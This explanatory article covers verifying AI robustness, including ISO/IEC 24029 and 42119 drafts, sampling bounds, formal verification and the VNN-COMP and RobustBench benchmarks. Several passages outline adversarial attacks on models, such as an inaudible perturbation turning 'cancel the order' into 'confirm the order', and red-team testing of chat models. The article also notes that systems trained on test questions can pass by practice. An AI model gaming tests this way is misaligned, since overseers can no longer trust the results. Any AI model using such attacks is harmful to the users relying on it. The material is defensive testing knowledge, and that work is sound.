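# Verifying the robustness of AI systems, at release and afterwards

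## What it means to verify robustness

Robustness is an AI system's ability to maintain its performance when conditions differ from the normal ones. Developers usually measure performance on test data that resemble the training data. In use, the system also has to handle worse microphones, different accents, new cameras and, occasionally, people trying to make it fail. Robustness verification means checking, by proof, sampling or attack, that a system meets a stated robustness requirement. Most of this checking happens before release, but the results can go out of date, and deciding when to repeat the checks is much of the difficulty.

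High scores on ordinary test data are a poor guide to robustness. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives two medical examples. One model diagnosed diabetic eye disease as well as certified ophthalmologists during development, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. Another detected pneumonia partly from incidental details, such as hooks at the edges of the X-ray images, which are no use in a hospital whose images lack them.

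### Stable in what respect, and against what

The bare claim that a system is robust gives people almost nothing to check. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) ask two questions about any such claim. The first is "robustness of what?", meaning which aspect of performance must stay stable. The second is "robustness to what?", meaning which perturbations the system must withstand. A perturbation is an accidental or deliberate change to the system's input or surroundings.

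The aspect of performance to test depends on which mistakes do the most harm. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that picks out videos safe for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter's owner will accept losing some harmless videos as long as nothing harmful gets through (high precision). A shop may accept false alarms if the cameras catch most of the thieves (high recall). A test that tracks only overall accuracy could miss a decline in either measure.

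The relevant perturbations vary just as much, even between similar systems. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that classify medical images. In a study of kidney cancer, the researchers attacked the network with images they had manipulated in six ways. In a study of tuberculosis, the researchers trained the network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both groups reported how well the network separated positive from negative cases before and after the images changed, but neither result could replace the other.

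Freiesleben and Grote turn the two questions into a definition with four parts: a target, which should stay stable; a modifier, which changes; a limited range of changes to consider; and a tolerance, the largest movement in the target that one will accept. The target T is robust to the modifier M if d(T, T_m) ≤ α for every change m in the chosen range, where T_m is the target after the change, d measures the distance between T and T_m, and α is the tolerance. A tool that supports clinical decisions needs a much smaller α than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers (their example).

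A draft part of ISO/IEC 24029, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on neural networks (ISO, 2025), uses the example of a speech recogniser for German as people speak it in Germany. Suppose the maker cares about the word error rate, roughly the share of words that the system transcribes wrongly, and that this is 5% in normal conditions.

The recogniser's domain of use is the range of inputs and conditions its maker intends it for. This includes background chatter and cheap microphones, but not Austrian German, which has its own words and pronunciation. The maker can still test the recogniser on Austrian speakers, and ISO recommends treating the result as information for users. A buyer in Vienna can then learn what to expect, although Austrian German remains outside the domain of use.

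A threshold is the limit that separates passing from failing. The maker might decide that street noise of a stated loudness may add at most two percentage points to a word error rate of 5%, so that 7% passes and 7.1% fails. ISO's draft requires the organisation to choose the limit before the assessment. Otherwise, it could look at the results and then pick a limit that the system meets.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a system and the data it processes in use. When the difference develops over time, engineers call it drift. Shift can occur even when every individual input is ordinary. ISO's draft gives the example of a speech recogniser whose domain contains equal numbers of men and women, but which then serves a group that is 80% male. If the word error rate were 7% for men and 3% for women, the average would rise from 5% to 6.2%,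 although no speaker's transcripts would be worse.

An attacker may also alter a recording, for example by adding a sound too faint for people to notice, so that a speech recogniser transcribes "cancel the order" as "confirm the order". To test for this, the maker needs a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may change, know and try. A recogniser may well withstand a caller who gets three attempts over a telephone line but fail against an attacker who has a copy of the network and can experiment on it for a week.

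The maker of an AI system has to check separately that it is robust to noise, dialect and deliberate alteration. Passing a noise test does not justify claiming robustness to the other two. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type.

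### Verification, monitoring and conformity assessment

Verification tests a system against a written requirement and ends in a pass or a fail. It doesn't assess whether the requirement suits the use, which is a matter for validation. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, follows an ISO standard in describing validation as confirmation by objective evidence that a product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. A speech recogniser could pass its noise test and still be wrong for an emergency call centre, because callers there shout.

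Monitoring is the collection of measurements from a system in use. For example, the maker of the recogniser might log how often callers repeat themselves. Such a log can provide evidence for a later check, but it doesn't set a pass mark by itself, and errors can rise for months without a response if nobody has decided at what level to act. Ongoing verification repeats the check after release, at set intervals or after a re-verification trigger, which is an event such as a model update, an incident or a newly found attack. NIST groups "ongoing testing or monitoring" together as ways to confirm that a deployed system performs as intended, but it is useful to distinguish them because a system can fail a verification check, while monitoring alone gives no pass or fail result.

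Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows that a product meets the requirements of a law or standard. It covers test results, documentation, risk management and anything else the rules require. The recogniser could pass every robustness test and still fail the assessment because its paperwork is missing. If the rules contain no threshold, it could also pass without showing much about its robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly distinguish testing, which produces observations, from auditing, in which someone judges whether those observations adequately support the claim.

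### Proof, sampling and attack

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set. For one recording, the set might contain every version in which no point of the sound wave moves by more than some small amount, and the property might be that the transcript stays the same. Proof is attractive because it covers every input in the set, including those that nobody has tried and those that an attacker has yet to invent. But the set needs a mathematical description, and while small numerical changes have one, "an Austrian accent" does not. Tamponi and colleagues point out that formal methods rest on restrictive assumptions, and ISO warns in its draft that they may be incomplete, meaning that they cannot settle every property. When a tool cannot settle a property, the result shows neither that the system is safe nor that it has a fault. Proofs also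 tend to cover only inputs close to particular examples, so proofs about a thousand recordings do not show that the system is robust on another. Research teams compare the tools that compute such proofs in a regular competition, VNN-COMP.

Sampling means running the system on inputs drawn from the domain of use, with or without perturbations, and counting the failures to estimate a failure rate with a margin of uncertainty. It can test the entire product, including the microphone, and it can test perturbations that nobody can write as an equation. For example, engineers can test for dialect by collecting recordings of people who speak it. Sampling also gives them specific failures to study. However, it cannot rule out failures too rare to appear in the sample, and the measured rate applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

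An attack is a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of attacked tasks) in which the system does what the attacker wanted. One reproducible success establishes that a weakness exists, but a failed attack establishes much less, since a better attacker may succeed later. Freiesleben and Grote report that common defences tend to work only against certain attacks, so a serious test includes an adaptive attack, which the testers design against the particular defence rather than take from a fixed list. A failed adaptive attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that the attack would succeed more often against unsafe systems than against safe ones. Kaur (2026) illustrates this with invented rates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and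 10% of safe ones, its failure shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If it would break 90% of both, its failure doesn't change the odds.

### What 3,000 clean trials leave open

How much a clean sample establishes is a matter of arithmetic. Let a failure be a transcript that gets the meaning of a request wrong, and suppose that the recogniser fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5%:

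(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Cook (2010) gives the same derivation in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
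|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column multiplies volume by failure probability, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does for chat models. The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. A recogniser that passed 3,000 trials without a failure may fail only once a year, but the trials do not rule out 1,000 failures a day. A maker who wants to rule that out has to run more trials or find another kind of evidence.

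When *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was published, keyhole surgery was booming and its practitioners were claiming zero mortality, or even zero complications, in their series of operations. The paper recommended that doctors who had seen no adverse events in a series of more than 30 patients use 3/n as the upper limit on the true rate, where n is the number of patients. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations could rule out a complication rate above 3% with 95% confidence, but could not conclude that the rate was zero.

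A clean result on a test of modest size is good evidence about common failures but close to no evidence about rare ones. Kaur calculates how far a clean result on 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing chat models) shifts the odds between the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at a given rate and the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. When they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 1.3. One can calculate how informative a clean result would be before spending any money on the test.

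Testers can also use the results as they come in to decide when to stop. The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tracks a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next input will produce a failure not seen before. It recomputes an upper bound on that probability after each trial, and testing ends once the bound drops below a preset limit. The bound remains valid under this repeated checking, which would invalidate the plain 3/n calculation.

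All of this depends on assumptions, and independence is often the first to fail. Three thousand clips from 30 speakers are not 3,000 independent trials, because a system that fails on one clip from a speaker will probably fail on the next. The effective n may be closer to 30, and the bound closer to 10%. The failure count also depends on what the testers define as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* uses three nested definitions, which give different failure rates for the same model: harmful answers only, then also any answer where the model should have refused, then also gibberish.

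The bound no longer applies when the inputs shift, because p is the failure rate on the kind of input in the sample. Suppose that the maker tested on speakers from Germany, that a tenth of callers now come from Austria, and that the recogniser fails on 5% of their requests. Those callers alone produce 5,000 failures a day, five times the supposed ceiling, even though the original test was sound. It is also hard to confirm that the inputs haven't shifted. According to Freiesleben and Grote, checking statistically that two complicated sets of data follow the same distribution takes vast amounts of data and computation, so in practice the assumption rests mainly on knowledge of the field, such as someone's judgement that the callers are much the same.

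An attacker invalidates the calculation more thoroughly, because the bound concerns inputs that arrive by chance and an attacker chooses them. If a system fails on 0.1% of random inputs, even an unskilled attacker who tries 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of causing at least one failure, by the same formula. The attacker can then reuse the input that worked. A skilled attacker with a copy of the network needs far fewer attempts, and the failure rate on chosen inputs can approach 100% while the rate on ordinary inputs stays at 0.1%.

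Finally, p is the failure rate of one particular system. An update creates a new system with its own failure rate, and the old trials are evidence about the system it replaced. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, argues that "the system" should include the prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards around a model, since changing any of these can alter what happens. He proposes that every piece of evidence carry a record of the exact configuration, an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. The proposal looks sensible, but he says that nobody has tested it in practice.

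A larger sample fixes none of these three defects, nor does it help if the developers trained the system on the test questions. According to Kaur, one condition for inferring behaviour in use from any test is that passing reflects a real property of the system rather than practice at passing.

### Who writes the standards

If no rules apply to a product, its maker decides which perturbations to test and where to set the threshold. Otherwise, four kinds of standard-setter share in the decision.

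Consensus bodies write the documents that most people mean by "standards". ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and any member interested in a subject has the right to sit on the committee for it. Its joint subcommittee with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), SC 42, handles artificial intelligence. Europe has three such organisations: CEN, CENELEC for electrical matters, and ETSI for telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, prepares standards in support of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Government agencies such as NIST publish frameworks and measurement methods, which in NIST's case are voluntary. NIST takes its definition of robustness directly from an ISO/IEC document, and it has also issued a report on monitoring AI systems after release. Regulators and legislators can compel compliance, but they often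 write requirements in general terms and leave others to set the numbers.

Research groups have no formal authority, but they can publish a benchmark, which is a fixed task set with a scoring rule. If enough people report scores on it, using it becomes common practice. Tamponi and colleagues name RobustBench for resistance to attack and WILDS for distribution shift. A benchmark ranks systems but sets no threshold for acceptable robustness. It can appear quickly but can also become obsolete within months.

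A consensus standard takes years to develop. At ISO, a national member usually proposes it, and a committee votes on whether to take it up. A group of experts then writes a working draft. The committee comments on a revised version, the committee draft, until its members are close enough to agreement. All national members then comment and vote on a draft international standard. If they want technical changes, a final draft goes to another vote. ISO then publishes the standard. The part of ISO/IEC 24029 with the German recogniser had reached the draft international standard stage in December 2025, and its front page still carried a warning that the text could change without notice and must not be referred to as an International Standard. Publication does not make a standard free to read. Tamponi and colleagues observe that copyright keeps many standards out of public view, and that researchers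 often fall back on their own definitions.

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to comply with it. A voluntary standard gains legal force when a contract requires it or a law refers to it. The European Union's harmonised standards fall in between. These are European standards written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a product that is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that uses its own method must provide its own evidence that the method satisfies the law.

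## The international standard for neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029

The draft with the German speech recogniser is the third part of ISO/IEC 24029, a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called its weights. The series gives developers and testers a common procedure and a list of things to record, but sets no minimum level of robustness.

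Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a 31-page technical report that gives an overview of methods. Like all technical reports, it contains information but no requirements, so a system cannot pass or fail it. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full International Standard on formal verification. Users describe the network mathematically, state the property they want it to have, and run a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no verdict. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which are mostly forms of sampling.

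CEN and CENELEC reissued Part 1, the overview, as a European document in 2023, and their committee JTC 21 collaborated on Part 2. Neither step makes either part a harmonised standard, so following them does not by itself create a legal presumption of conformity.

Part 3 has taken longer. ISO/IEC registered the project in August 2023, and SC 42's working group on trustworthiness had its draft ready in December 2025. The British Standards Institution released the same text for comment in February 2026 as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (BSI, 2026), and ISO closed the vote among its national members on 28 April. Both a draft and a final draft need approval from at least 75% of the members who vote, according to ISO's monthly bulletin (2026). The wording of the December draft may still change before publication, as Part 2's did, and not all of the changes to Part 2 were improvements.

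ISO/IEC 24029 has few alternatives. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) collected 886 published and draft standards from five committees for GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical devices. They screened titles, then scopes, and kept 28 published standards as relevant, but chose only Parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 for detailed study. The choice is unsurprising because the team was looking for robustness, but it suggests that few AI standards deal directly with the subject.

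### Four properties a network may need

Part 2 describes four properties and allows that others may turn up.

Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. If a network labels a photograph "car", a tester can check whether the label stays the same for every rotation of up to 5 degrees, or find how far the photograph can be rotated before the label changes. ISO/IEC recommends stability for networks that make decisions, such as sorting images into classes. It makes little sense for a chaotic system, where a small change in the input should produce a very different output.

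Sensitivity is how much a network's output varies when its input changes, and it suits networks that produce numbers. If a network predicts how many hours an engine has left before it needs repair, the network's maker might require that a one-degree change in the temperature reading never shift the prediction by more than ten hours.

The note on sensitivity in the published Part 2 is best ignored, because it contradicts the definition printed just above it. According to the note, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". In the draft, ISO/IEC (2022) gave the opposite explanation, that sensitivity means responding to a change when the change is informative. The published wording looks like an editing slip, perhaps copied from the matching note on stability.

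Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output most. A tester would want a vehicle detector to rely on the wheels and not on the road behind them. The pneumonia detector that learned from hooks at the edge of the X-ray could score well on more images from the same hospital, but a relevance check might well reveal its reliance on the hooks. Assessing relevance requires judgement. Two networks can rank their inputs quite differently and both be acceptable, so ISO/IEC advises testers to agree beforehand on how to settle disputes, for example by a vote. In the draft of Part 3, ISO adds that each analysis holds for only one input, and that generalising from people's subjective readings amplifies their bias.

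Reachability applies to a network that acts repeatedly, where each action affects the situation it faces next. ISO/IEC's example is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A series of turns can end in a collision even if no single turn looks wrong. The tester specifies states that the aircraft must reach or must never reach, and supplies a model of how the surroundings respond to each action. If the surroundings behave randomly, the result is a probability of reaching those states. Sampling works poorly for reachability because the number of possible sequences is enormous and only a few may be dangerous. ISO's draft recommends statistical methods for reachability only where the network has a small enough range of outputs, and warns that testers will struggle to estimate the probability of the sequences they missed.

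### From inception to retirement

The draft of Part 3 covers a neural network's whole life cycle. ISO standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the draft uses "should" for some checks that one might expect to be compulsory.

Suppose a camera over a conveyor belt sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe. At inception, before building the system, the maker has to document the robustness objectives and how it will measure them. ISO recommends working from the top down, starting with the intended surroundings and deriving from them perturbations such as dim lamps, dust on the lens and wet fruit. The maker must also set thresholds and justify them in writing.

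A maker can get round this by setting no threshold at inception. It must then set one during design and development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". By then it may know that its sorter loses five points of accuracy in dim light, so it can set a limit of six points and still have fixed it before the official assessment. It has to justify the choice, but the draft gives no criteria for judging the justification.

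During development, the maker describes its data (ranges, expected distribution, missing values, noise) and may discover risks it hadn't thought of, each of which needs its own threshold. ISO calls this approach bottom-up because it starts from observed perturbations, including failures in the field.

During verification and validation, the maker tests each part of the domain of use against the relevant threshold, so good results under bright lamps cannot make up for bad ones under dim lamps. The maker must test each perturbation separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. Dust and dim light might each lower accuracy by one point on their own, but by six points together. The test data should also be independent of the training data in content, as far as is practical, because a second photograph of a tomato from the training set would be a weak test.

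The next check comes when the maker moves the network to different hardware. Small chips often store numbers with fewer digits and may add them in a different order, which alters the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. It computes 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A network performs a great many such sums, so a tomato close to the boundary can change class even though nobody has changed the weights. ISO only recommends checking that the thresholds still hold after such a move. A requirement would have been reasonable, because these conversions are so common.

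Once the sorter is in use with fixed weights, the draft does require the maker to regularly collect data that represent actual use and test the network on them against the thresholds used at validation. The data have to be new because a fixed network will normally keep getting the same score on the old test set, even if the farm has switched to a paler variety of tomato. Keeping the same thresholds prevents the maker from relaxing them as performance declines.

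The maker has to decide how often "regularly" is, based on its risk assessment. The only guidance is a remark that high-risk applications would need more frequent checks. Yearly testing could comply for a tomato sorter, and also for a network that looks for cracks in aircraft parts if the risk assessment were lenient enough.

If a network keeps learning in use, the maker has to test each updated version on both the new data and the old, and keep the results. It makes sense to include the old data because a network that adapts to pale tomatoes may get worse at red ones, and a test on the new data alone would miss this.

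A full re-evaluation, for example at mid-life, repeats the initial verification and validation as well as the checks made in operation. The maker must document how the network and its domain have changed. The draft does not require anyone to plan a re-evaluation, so these requirements apply only if the life cycle includes one. ISO also recommends a final assessment when the network is retired, mainly to help whoever designs its replacement.

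This list of re-verification triggers omits incidents and newly discovered attacks. The draft also doesn't specify what happens when a maker replaces a fixed network with a retrained one, though presumably the new version goes through verification again. A company with a good risk process would cover these cases anyway, but one that does only what the text requires could learn of a successful attack on its product and still wait until the next scheduled test to re-verify it.

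### How the draft turns measurements into a verdict

The draft describes five families of measures. Two are only for comparing networks. One of these estimates the smallest perturbation that would change a decision, and the other examines how sharply the network's output surface curves. ISO advises against using either alone as an absolute assessment. The remaining three can produce a pass or a fail.

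The simplest measure is the performance drop. The tester measures the network's performance in expected conditions, then uses the same method in unexpected ones and calculates the difference. The network counts as robust to those unexpected conditions if the drop is smaller than the threshold. Someone has to label every test input with the correct answer.

A targeted test checks how a network responds to one perturbation that the tester understands well enough to generate. ISO takes its examples from CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software. The tester swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to the end of a social media post, and checks whether the output changes. The score is the percentage of cases that fail. Because the test compares two outputs of the same network, it can work without correct answers, which makes it easy to repeat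 in operation but also means that a network passes if it gives the same wrong answer twice.

The third measure estimates the probability that the network violates a robustness property, and compares it with a critical probability that the maker set beforehand. It is meant for very low failure rates, which would take millions of plain trials to check.

One method that ISO cites splits the search into stages. Suppose the sorter gives each picture a ripeness score and calls the tomato ripe above 50. The tester starts with a picture that scores 90 and makes 1,000 noisy versions of it. She keeps the 100 with the lowest scores, generates 1,000 more that score no higher than the highest of those, keeps the lowest 100 again, and continues until the scores fall below 50. If this takes six rounds, and each round keeps a tenth, the estimated probability of a score below 50 is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.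 The method can produce this estimate with tens of thousands of runs instead of several million.

The estimate is only as good as the description of the noise that the tester uses to sample pictures, and because it comes from a sample, it proves nothing about the pictures she didn't test.

Under the same heading, the draft includes measures of how confident a network is, and treats consistently high confidence as a sign of robustness. This seems to be the weakest part of the text, because networks can be confident and wrong, and attackers look for inputs that produce such errors.

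The two-sentence clause on measuring resistance to attack suggests counting misclassifications when the attacker may change the input by no more than a fixed amount, and names a few standard techniques for finding such changes. It doesn't require an adaptive attack, or a threat model that covers more than the size of the change, so a maker could follow it by running one old attack from a public software library.

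### A drop of five points

Suppose the tomato sorter gets 94% of 1,000 normal pictures right and 89% of 1,000 different, noisy pictures. If the maker allows a drop of at most 3 points, the sorter fails, because the measured drop is 5 points.

Another 2,000 pictures would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error of the difference between two independent proportions is

√(0.94 × 0.06/1000 + 0.89 × 0.11/1000) ≈ 0.0124

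or 1.24 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true drop runs from about 2.6 to 7.4 points. The permitted 3 points lie inside it. The sorter probably does exceed its limit, but the data don't quite establish that at the usual standard of evidence.

The December 2025 draft does not require a confidence interval. The tester compares the measured drop directly with the threshold, whatever the sample size. Confidence intervals appear only in an example about retraining a network on resampled data.

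Failing the sorter on this evidence seems fair enough, since the maker can always collect more. The omission matters more when a network passes. If the sorter had scored 92% on the noisy pictures, the measured drop would be 2 points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 4.2, and the sorter would pass. A regulator who wanted the whole interval below 3 points would reject that result and ask for about 5,000 pictures of each kind. Under the draft's rule, a sorter with a true drop of 4 points has about a one in five chance of passing on samples of 1,000. If the maker can try again with new pictures after a failure, the chance of passing at least once rises to more than one in three. The draft has no rule on second attempts.

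The design of the test matters as much as its size. The maker could photograph 1,000 tomatoes and add noise to copies of the same pictures, producing what ISO calls minimal pairs. Suppose noise turns 55 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy still falls from 94% to 89%, but now only the 60 changed answers contribute to the uncertainty. The standard error of the drop is √(60 − 50²/1000)/1000, or about 0.76 points.

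| Test data, with 94% right before noise and 89% after | 95% interval for the drop, in points |
|---|---|
| 100 normal pictures and 100 different noisy ones | −2.7 to 12.7 |
| 1,000 normal pictures and 1,000 different noisy ones | 2.6 to 7.4 |
| 2,000 normal pictures and 2,000 different noisy ones | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| 1,000 pictures, each with and without noise | 3.5 to 6.5 |

The test in the bottom row needs at most half as many photographs as the one above it to answer the question. ISO notes in its draft that testers more commonly use separate sets to measure performance drops and pairs for targeted tests. Using separate sets to measure a drop wastes data when pairs are available. Pairs aren't available for some perturbations, such as a change in tomato variety, which requires photographing a different tomato. All the figures assume that the pictures are independent, so they can't all come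 from one crate.

A maker can report intervals without being told to. But a document about statistical methods could reasonably have required one.

### What the standard leaves to its user

Someone who follows the draft of Part 3 will have a record of the intended domain, the perturbations, the thresholds and the reasons for them, the source of the test data, and the results at each stage. With this record, an outsider can object, for example, that the maker never considered wet fruit, or that a limit of six points looks suspiciously close to the measured five.

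Under the draft, the maker sets the numerical threshold, and ISO asks only that it take account of the task, the domain, the context, existing knowledge and good practice. Two firms can therefore sell tomato sorters that both follow the standard, one with a threshold of 2 points and the other with a threshold of 10.

There is a good case for leaving the number open. A limit means little until someone has specified the perturbation, since a 3-point drop in accuracy under faint noise may be more worrying than a 10-point drop under heavy noise. The same drop also means different things for different systems. A fall from 94% to 91% increases errors by half, from 6 in 100 to 9, while a fall from 99.5% to 96.5% multiplies them by seven. The consequences of an error also vary, from a few soft tomatoes to a faulty aircraft part. Tamponi and colleagues argue on similar grounds for standards specific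 to each context. A general AI committee has no particular knowledge of tomatoes or aircraft, and any figure it picked would have to get through a process that in this case had already taken more than two and a half years when the vote closed.

These arguments apply to the threshold, but they work less well for the other things the draft leaves open. ISO could have required the maker, whatever the product, to report the uncertainty of its result and to retest after a serious incident, because both rules would suit tomatoes and aircraft parts equally.

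The series covers only systems that contain neural networks, so a credit model made of decision trees falls outside it, although much of the procedure would carry over. ISO accepts that robustness can come from an organisation rather than from the network. For example, a tomato sorter might detect that a picture is unlike anything in its domain and pass the tomato to a person. The test would then measure how reliably the sorter detects such pictures.

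Chatbots are neural networks and so fall within the scope, but the measures fit them poorly. In the draft, stability means an unchanged output, but a chatbot can give two different correct answers to the same question. A tester could measure a drop in performance instead if someone can score the answers, but any scoring mistakes would affect the result. Formal verification fits chatbots even less well, because Part 2 requires users to describe the domain through clearly defined attributes, and ISO/IEC points out that the number of valid English sentences is infinite. A tester can cap the length of a sentence, but the cap doesn't specify what the sentence means. According to ISO/IEC, the hardest part of a transformer (the usual design for language models) to verify is self-attention, the mechanism that weighs each part of a text against the others.

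### ISO/IEC 42119, the series on testing AI

The same subcommittee is preparing a broader series, ISO/IEC 42119, *Testing of AI*. Its documents concern AI systems in general, so they apply to the decision-tree lender as well as to neural networks. One part covers benchmarks for systems that people use through written prompts.

Part 3 of that series (ISO/IEC, 2025) gives guidance on verification and validation analysis. It covers formal verification, simulation and evaluation, which complement testing, but leaves out testing itself despite the series title. Engineers can use formal methods from early in development, but they need a prototype before they can use simulation. Simulation is most useful for machines such as driverless cars, because their makers cannot physically test them in every kind of weather and traffic. Evaluation includes statistical analysis, benchmarks and calibration,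 which compares a network's confidence with its accuracy. If the sorter is 90% confident about each tomato in a batch, it should be right about nine in ten of them. Calibration matters for robustness whenever the system hands its doubtful cases to a person, because an overconfident sorter hands over too few.

ISO/IEC also explains in this draft why a check at release is not enough, and gives an example that no test set could have covered. Developers tested self-driving technology on roads where nearly all the other vehicles had human drivers. As self-driving vehicles multiply, they change their own operating conditions because each meets more of the others, and the right behaviour becomes hard to specify in advance. ISO/IEC advises organisations to allow for software updates and new data when they plan their analysis. After release, an organisation can return a system to design and development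 because of the results.

The draft sets no thresholds and prescribes no single method for all systems. It is meant to become a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or agreement on a full standard is not expected soon. Voting on the final draft ran from 18 July to 12 September 2025, and in October ISO/IEC referred the text back to the committee.

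## Research benchmarks for image classifiers, VNN-COMP and RobustBench

In the most studied form of robustness for image classifiers, a network is robust on a picture it labels correctly if altering the pixels slightly, each up to a fixed limit, never changes the label. Two public benchmarks concentrate on this property. In VNN-COMP, a yearly competition, verification programs try either to prove that a network is robust on a picture or to find an alteration that changes the label. RobustBench, a leaderboard for image classifiers, only looks for such alterations and ranks classifiers by how often a standard set of attacks fails.

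Write x for the picture as a list of pixel values, c for its correct class and f_k(x) for the score that the network gives class k. The network picks the class with the highest score. It is robust at x if

f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other class j and every x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for all i

where ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. ISO/IEC 24029-2 calls this kind of property stability. Pixel values usually have 256 levels, and researchers commonly set ε between 1/255 and 8/255 of the full range, or one to eight levels.

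Nobody can check the property by trying every altered picture. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a popular collection sorted into ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. If each value can go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, one photograph has 3^3072 versions, a number with 1,466 digits.

### A proof on a network with two neurons

Imagine a picture with a single pixel of brightness 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let ε be 0.1. An attacker can then set the brightness x anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network computes

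y = 0.3 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x)

where y is the score of the correct class minus the score of its only rival, so the label stays correct while y is above zero. ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. Each ReLU here is one neuron.

The simplest method of proof carries a range of values through the network. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.2. The second ReLU's output has the same range. In the worst case both output 0.2, so y is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1.

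A lower bound of −0.1 doesn't rule out a wrong label. It doesn't show that one occurs either, because the calculation let both neurons output 0.2 at once, whereas the first does so only at x = 0.6 and the second only at x = 0.4.

Splitting the range at x = 0.5 removes the problem. Between 0.4 and 0.5, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first neuron outputs 0 and the second subtracts at most 0.2. That gives y ≥ 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first subtracts at most 0.2, so the bound is again 0.1. The two halves cover every permitted x, so y is always at least 0.1 and the label never changes.

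A second method, linear relaxation, gets there without splitting. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For an input z between −0.2 and 0.2, the line is z/2 + 0.1. Substituting 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x for z gives

ReLU(2x − 1) ≤ x − 0.4
ReLU(1 − 2x) ≤ 0.6 − x

The right-hand sides add up to 0.2 whatever x is, so y ≥ 0.1. Unlike the plain ranges, the lines reflect that both neurons depend on the same x.

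The lines have some slack, though. At x = 0.5 each allows an output of 0.1, while the true output is 0. In a deep network the slack in one layer loosens the bounds in the next, and after enough layers the final bound may be useless. Verifiers then combine the two methods in a procedure called branch-and-bound. The program calculates a bound with lines. If the bound is too loose, it picks a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, splits the problem into one case for each sign, and bounds each case separately. It drops every case it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until it has proved them all, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

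Large networks are slow to verify because there can be so many cases to check. If the signs of 30 neurons are unsettled, there may be 2^30 cases, about a billion, and each additional unsettled neuron doubles the maximum. Good programs prove most cases in bulk, but a larger network usually has more unsettled neurons and more layers in which slack builds up. A larger ε also leaves more signs unsettled. Splitting the input range, as in the example, works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture gives 2^3072 boxes.

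### How VNN-COMP works

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest round, in which eleven teams entered thirteen programs.

Each instance in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits should add up to no more than six hours. Networks and properties come in shared file formats (ONNX and VNN-LIB), so every program gets the same problem. The organisers run all the programs on rented machines of equal cost.

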